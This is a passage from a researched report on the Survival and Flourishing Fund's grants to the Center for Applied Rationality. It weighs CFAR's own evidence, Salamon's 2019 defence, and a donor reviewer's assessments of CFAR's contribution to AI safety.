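SFF's list has no grants for CFAR's own work from 2023 to 2025. CFAR continued to receive money for other projects, starting with $1,733,000 for Lightcone in the first half of 2023. For the second half of that year, Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $410,000 for Lightcone and $49,000 for two smaller projects. In 2024, SFF's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications, recommended another $1,920,000 for Lightcone. The list also has two identical entries of $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros, one of Lightcone's team leads, to prototype hardware for governing the use of AI chips.

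This comes to about $4.3 million, more than SFF had recommended for hosted projects in the previous four years. It brings the total with CFAR as the receiving charity to $10.3 million by the end of 2024, of which only about a fifth was for CFAR itself. Lightcone then became its own charity and received its grant in SFF's main 2024 round directly.

CFAR appears again under its own name in 2026, with a $5,000 grant from Tallinn in a round of $63.64 million. That was less than 0.01% of the total, and only one applicant on the list received less. Lightcone got $3,189,000 in the same round, plus a promise of up to $493,000 more if it raised money elsewhere. CFAR's grant may have been so small because it only just reached the cutoff on one Recommender's curve, or because it had asked for very little.

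## What reviewers, critics and CFAR's leaders said of its value to AI safety

SFF published no reasons for its grants to CFAR, so arguments about CFAR's value to AI safety have to come from other sources. CFAR itself made the first of these arguments between 2015 and 2019.

### CFAR's own evidence

Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists a longitudinal study, probably from 2015, covering workshops held between February 2014 and April 2015. A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so it can show whether participants changed after a workshop. Showing that the workshop caused the change requires a comparison with similar people who did not attend, because people who sign up to improve their thinking may be about to change something in their lives anyway.

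The dates are a bigger problem for judging the value to AI safety. These workshops all took place before the MIRI Summer Fellows Program of July 2015, and well before CFAR made AI safety its explicit aim in December 2016. Even if participants benefited greatly, that would not show that anyone did better safety research as a result.

In January 2017, a month after Salamon announced the new aim, CFAR published case studies of its effect on existential risk, covering MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Arbital, an online discussion platform. Case studies suit this question better than averages because most of CFAR's value could have come from a handful of participants. But CFAR picked the cases, and a donor can't tell from a few successes how many workshops led to nothing. Open Philanthropy had already given two of the three as examples for its 2016 grant.

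CFAR published an impact report on 16 December 2017, the same day as its fundraising appeal. The appeal gave CFAR a reason to count generously, though that doesn't make its figures wrong. Open Philanthropy renewed its support a month later but still wanted adequate evidence about careers.

The early evidence also became less useful as the staff changed. In May 2019 Duncan Sabien, who had helped shape CFAR and had just left, expected the CFAR of 2019 and 2020 to look quite different from before. If Sabien was right, a Recommender reading the older studies later that year was learning mostly about CFAR as it used to be.

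By then CFAR had a more relevant figure, its count of 24 graduates who had later decided to work on AI safety. The public figure doesn't show how many of them made that decision because of CFAR. The field would have gained six people if a quarter of them did, and eighteen if three quarters did.

### Salamon's defence in December 2019

CFAR took questions on LessWrong that December, during its fundraiser. The session drew 329 comments, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. One person asked what CFAR was for, since a colleague of Salamon's had more or less admitted that CFAR's staff were bad at explaining its purpose.

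Salamon's best attempt was to call CFAR the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios", a name staff had been joking about for months. Singularity scenarios are futures in which AI far more capable than people transforms the world. Salamon argued that in everyday life, people can decide what to believe by relying on received wisdom, or by trying something and seeing what happens. Neither helps much with a future unlike anything in the past, so people have to rely on long chains of reasoning, which Salamon had often seen go wrong.

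Salamon thought that taking these scenarios seriously typically disoriented people more than losing a deeply held childhood religion. Someone who learns that God is a poor explanation of the fossil record may wrongly conclude that their friends' lives no longer mean anything. Similarly, someone who becomes convinced that the whole future is at stake may wonder whether they are still allowed to spend money on themselves, or whether ordinary moral rules still apply. They may go to the beach to avoid burnout and now find their friends' conversation meaningless. Some people, having accepted one strange argument that their neighbours reject, start accepting much worse ones.

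Salamon regarded all of these as correctable mistakes and said that many people overcame them. CFAR's job was to collect what had helped earlier people do so and pass it on.

This case differs from the one Salamon made in 2016, which was about improving researchers' thinking. The two are compatible, but they need different evidence. Better forecasts would support the 2016 case. To judge the newer one, a donor would want to know whether people who had been through CFAR's programmes stayed steadier and made fewer rash decisions than similar people who hadn't. One reader asked how many of CFAR's staff shared the new vision, how long they had held it and what had come before it, which a donor deciding whether to fund another year would also have wanted to know.

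#### AIRCS and the ordinary workshops

CFAR had spent about half of its staff workshop-days in the previous year on programmes for potential AI safety researchers, which it ran with MIRI. Participants discussed whether AI posed a serious risk, how they would try to make a very capable system safe, and how to keep their common sense when so much was at stake. Many came for a few days, went back to their job or university for some months while they absorbed the ideas, and then returned.

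Salamon thought the main purpose of these workshops was to help people find their bearings alongside researchers who had done so or were trying to. Salamon objected to calling them outreach or a way of getting people to change careers, though they did have those effects. Salamon also used them to experiment with group culture that might help research flourish, hoping that MIRI and other teams could eventually benefit.

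That purpose is coherent and might well be more valuable than recruitment. But CFAR published counts of hires, which can't show whether the people hired were better oriented than they would otherwise have been.

Salamon was at first careful even about hires. An early version of the answer referred to "N hires", without filling in the number, and conceded that some of them, though not all, would have happened without the programmes. After a reader pointed out the missing number, Salamon wrote instead that the programmes had helped to educate a "sizable number" of MIRI's hires and a smaller number of people elsewhere, and dropped the concession. The edit may not mean much, because the original sentence broke off halfway and Salamon promised more details later. But the first version was franker about whether the hires would have happened anyway, which was what a donor most needed to know.

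CFAR's ordinary workshops, reunions and other events unrelated to AI took up about 30% of staff workshop-days over two years. Salamon said that effective altruists often asked why CFAR bothered with these events. Part of her answer was that spreading unusual mental techniques was a "tricky and scary thing to do", and thoughtful people from many backgrounds could tell the staff which techniques helped them and which caused trouble. She said that if CFAR taught only future AI researchers, it might lose touch with common sense and end up with methods that suited nobody else.

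This is a good reason to run some ordinary workshops, but it means they contribute to AI safety mostly indirectly, by improving the AI programmes. The argument, like Habryka's more direct case for the workshops, became much weaker once the pandemic stopped them.

Readers' replies to Salamon were mostly friendly, but some raised difficulties. One reader asked how CFAR helped people out of these confusions in practice, and whether Salamon had resolved them personally, since several still puzzled the reader. Another had the impression that people working full-time at organisations concerned with the long-term future suffered from them less than others who took the same scenarios seriously. This reader was very unsure why, but suggested that such people might have recovered before they were hired, or that it might help to have colleagues who shared their worries and would notice if they were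 struggling. If colleagues are the main reason, a job in AI safety already provides much of what Salamon wanted CFAR to provide, and CFAR matters mainly to people who don't yet have such a job.

A third reader thought that losing one's old values was a necessary stage of growing up and that LessWrong already had plenty of writing to guide people out of it, so introducing them to AI risk within that community was fairly benign. Salamon replied that good reasoning was not enough, because ordinary habits have survived a great deal of experience and people lose something when they discard them, even if they have to go beyond them. Salamon admitted that people might not be able to keep the robustness of those habits in such unfamiliar circumstances.

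### A yearly review for donors

A donor with a background in institutional investment, who compared CFAR with other charities, saw its value differently. From 2016 to 2021, the donor published a yearly review of organisations working on AI safety, comparing what each had produced with what it had spent. The reviews concentrated on research papers because they were much easier to assess than outreach.

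CFAR hardly appears in these reviews. In 2019, 2020 and 2021 the reviewer listed the organisations that had been sent drafts of their entries to check, and CFAR was not on any of the three lists. The reviewer discussed CFAR's AIRCS workshops under MIRI instead, and said they seemed "very valuable" as a way into the field for technically talented people, whose shortage the reviewer considered one of the main obstacles to progress. The workshops had also led to hires at MIRI and elsewhere. However, the reviewer had no first-hand experience of them and did not estimate how many hires depended on them.

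The reviewer's method was bound to undervalue CFAR. If CFAR's workshops made researchers wiser, the benefit would appear in other organisations' papers, and readers could not tell how much of it was due to CFAR. By contrast, AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run programme, brought newcomers together for ten days to produce publishable research. The reviewer had never attended that either, but could give it its own entry in 2019 and discuss four of its papers.

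Still, the reviewer had a reasonable argument for judging organisations by their results. The reviewer thought some donors in the San Francisco Bay Area mainly looked for someone very clever who "gets it" and then funded that person. In the reviewer's view, this had some merit but risked giving too much to skilled talkers and to the donor's own social circle. The reviewer preferred the way companies raise money. People with close knowledge should fund a new organisation first, and it should move on to less expert donors as it builds a record outsiders can check. The reviewer didn't apply this to CFAR, but CFAR doesn't fit this pattern well, because in 2019, when it was eight years old, Habryka's case for it still relied on trusting its staff's judgement.

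The 2019 review also differs from the LTFF's account of why the fund did not pay CFAR's second grant that year. The fund had recommended two grants to CFAR, totalling $300,000, which made CFAR its largest intended recipient, with just over 20% of the money. According to the reviewer, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, did not approve the second $150,000, and a private donor then supplied it. The LTFF said the donor's offer had made the grant unnecessary. The fund's version is probably safer, because the fund was closer to the events. If the reviewer was right, another institution had hesitated over CFAR at about the time SFF made its first grant.

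The reviewer planned personal donations every year, and none went directly to CFAR. The choices in 2019 were the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Ought and the LTFF, and by 2021 only the LTFF remained. This is weak evidence against CFAR, because the reviewer never fully assessed it, but CFAR plainly wasn't an obvious choice for a well-informed donor who thought highly of its main AI programme.

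#### What became of MIRI's research

MIRI, where 16 of CFAR's 24 graduates had gone, had kept most of its results private by default since 2018. The reviewer saw good reasons for this, since some findings might be dangerous to publish, but pointed out that secrecy could also hide a failure to produce anything. The reviewer had supported MIRI for many years but stopped donating in 2019 because of the secrecy. Someone giving to CFAR to supply MIRI with researchers had to trust CFAR about the recruits as well as MIRI about the research.

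In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding it down. Most of its engineering staff left. CFAR had not published how many of its 16 graduates worked on that programme, and some may have taken what they learned to other safety organisations. Even so, the announcement weakened the best numerical evidence for CFAR's contribution to AI safety, and it came months before SFF recommended $1,207,000 for CFAR.

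The reviewer also noted in 2021 that the AIRCS workshops appeared to have ended because of the pandemic. If so, the one reason in the reviews for valuing CFAR's current work no longer applied.

#### The reviewer on SFF

In 2019 the reviewer called SFF's allocation method innovative but declined to assess the grants, citing a conflict of interest. The 2020 review estimated that about two-thirds of the money in SFF's first round that year went to AI-related work. CFAR received nothing for its own use in that round.

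The 2021 review came closest to a verdict. It listed CFAR's $1.2 million among SFF's largest grants but did not comment on it. SFF had distributed about $19.4 million in two rounds, and the reviewer would have funded about 75% of it. The other quarter is nearly $4.9 million, so the reviewer could have rejected CFAR's whole grant and still funded 75% of the total.

By then the reviewer had many conflicts of interest, and said that another ethical obligation prevented disclosing them individually. The reviewer told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review, so even the 75% is not an independent check on SFF's judgement. The reviewer also said that almost everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy's work had taken its money or might want to. CFAR's assessors came from the same small field.
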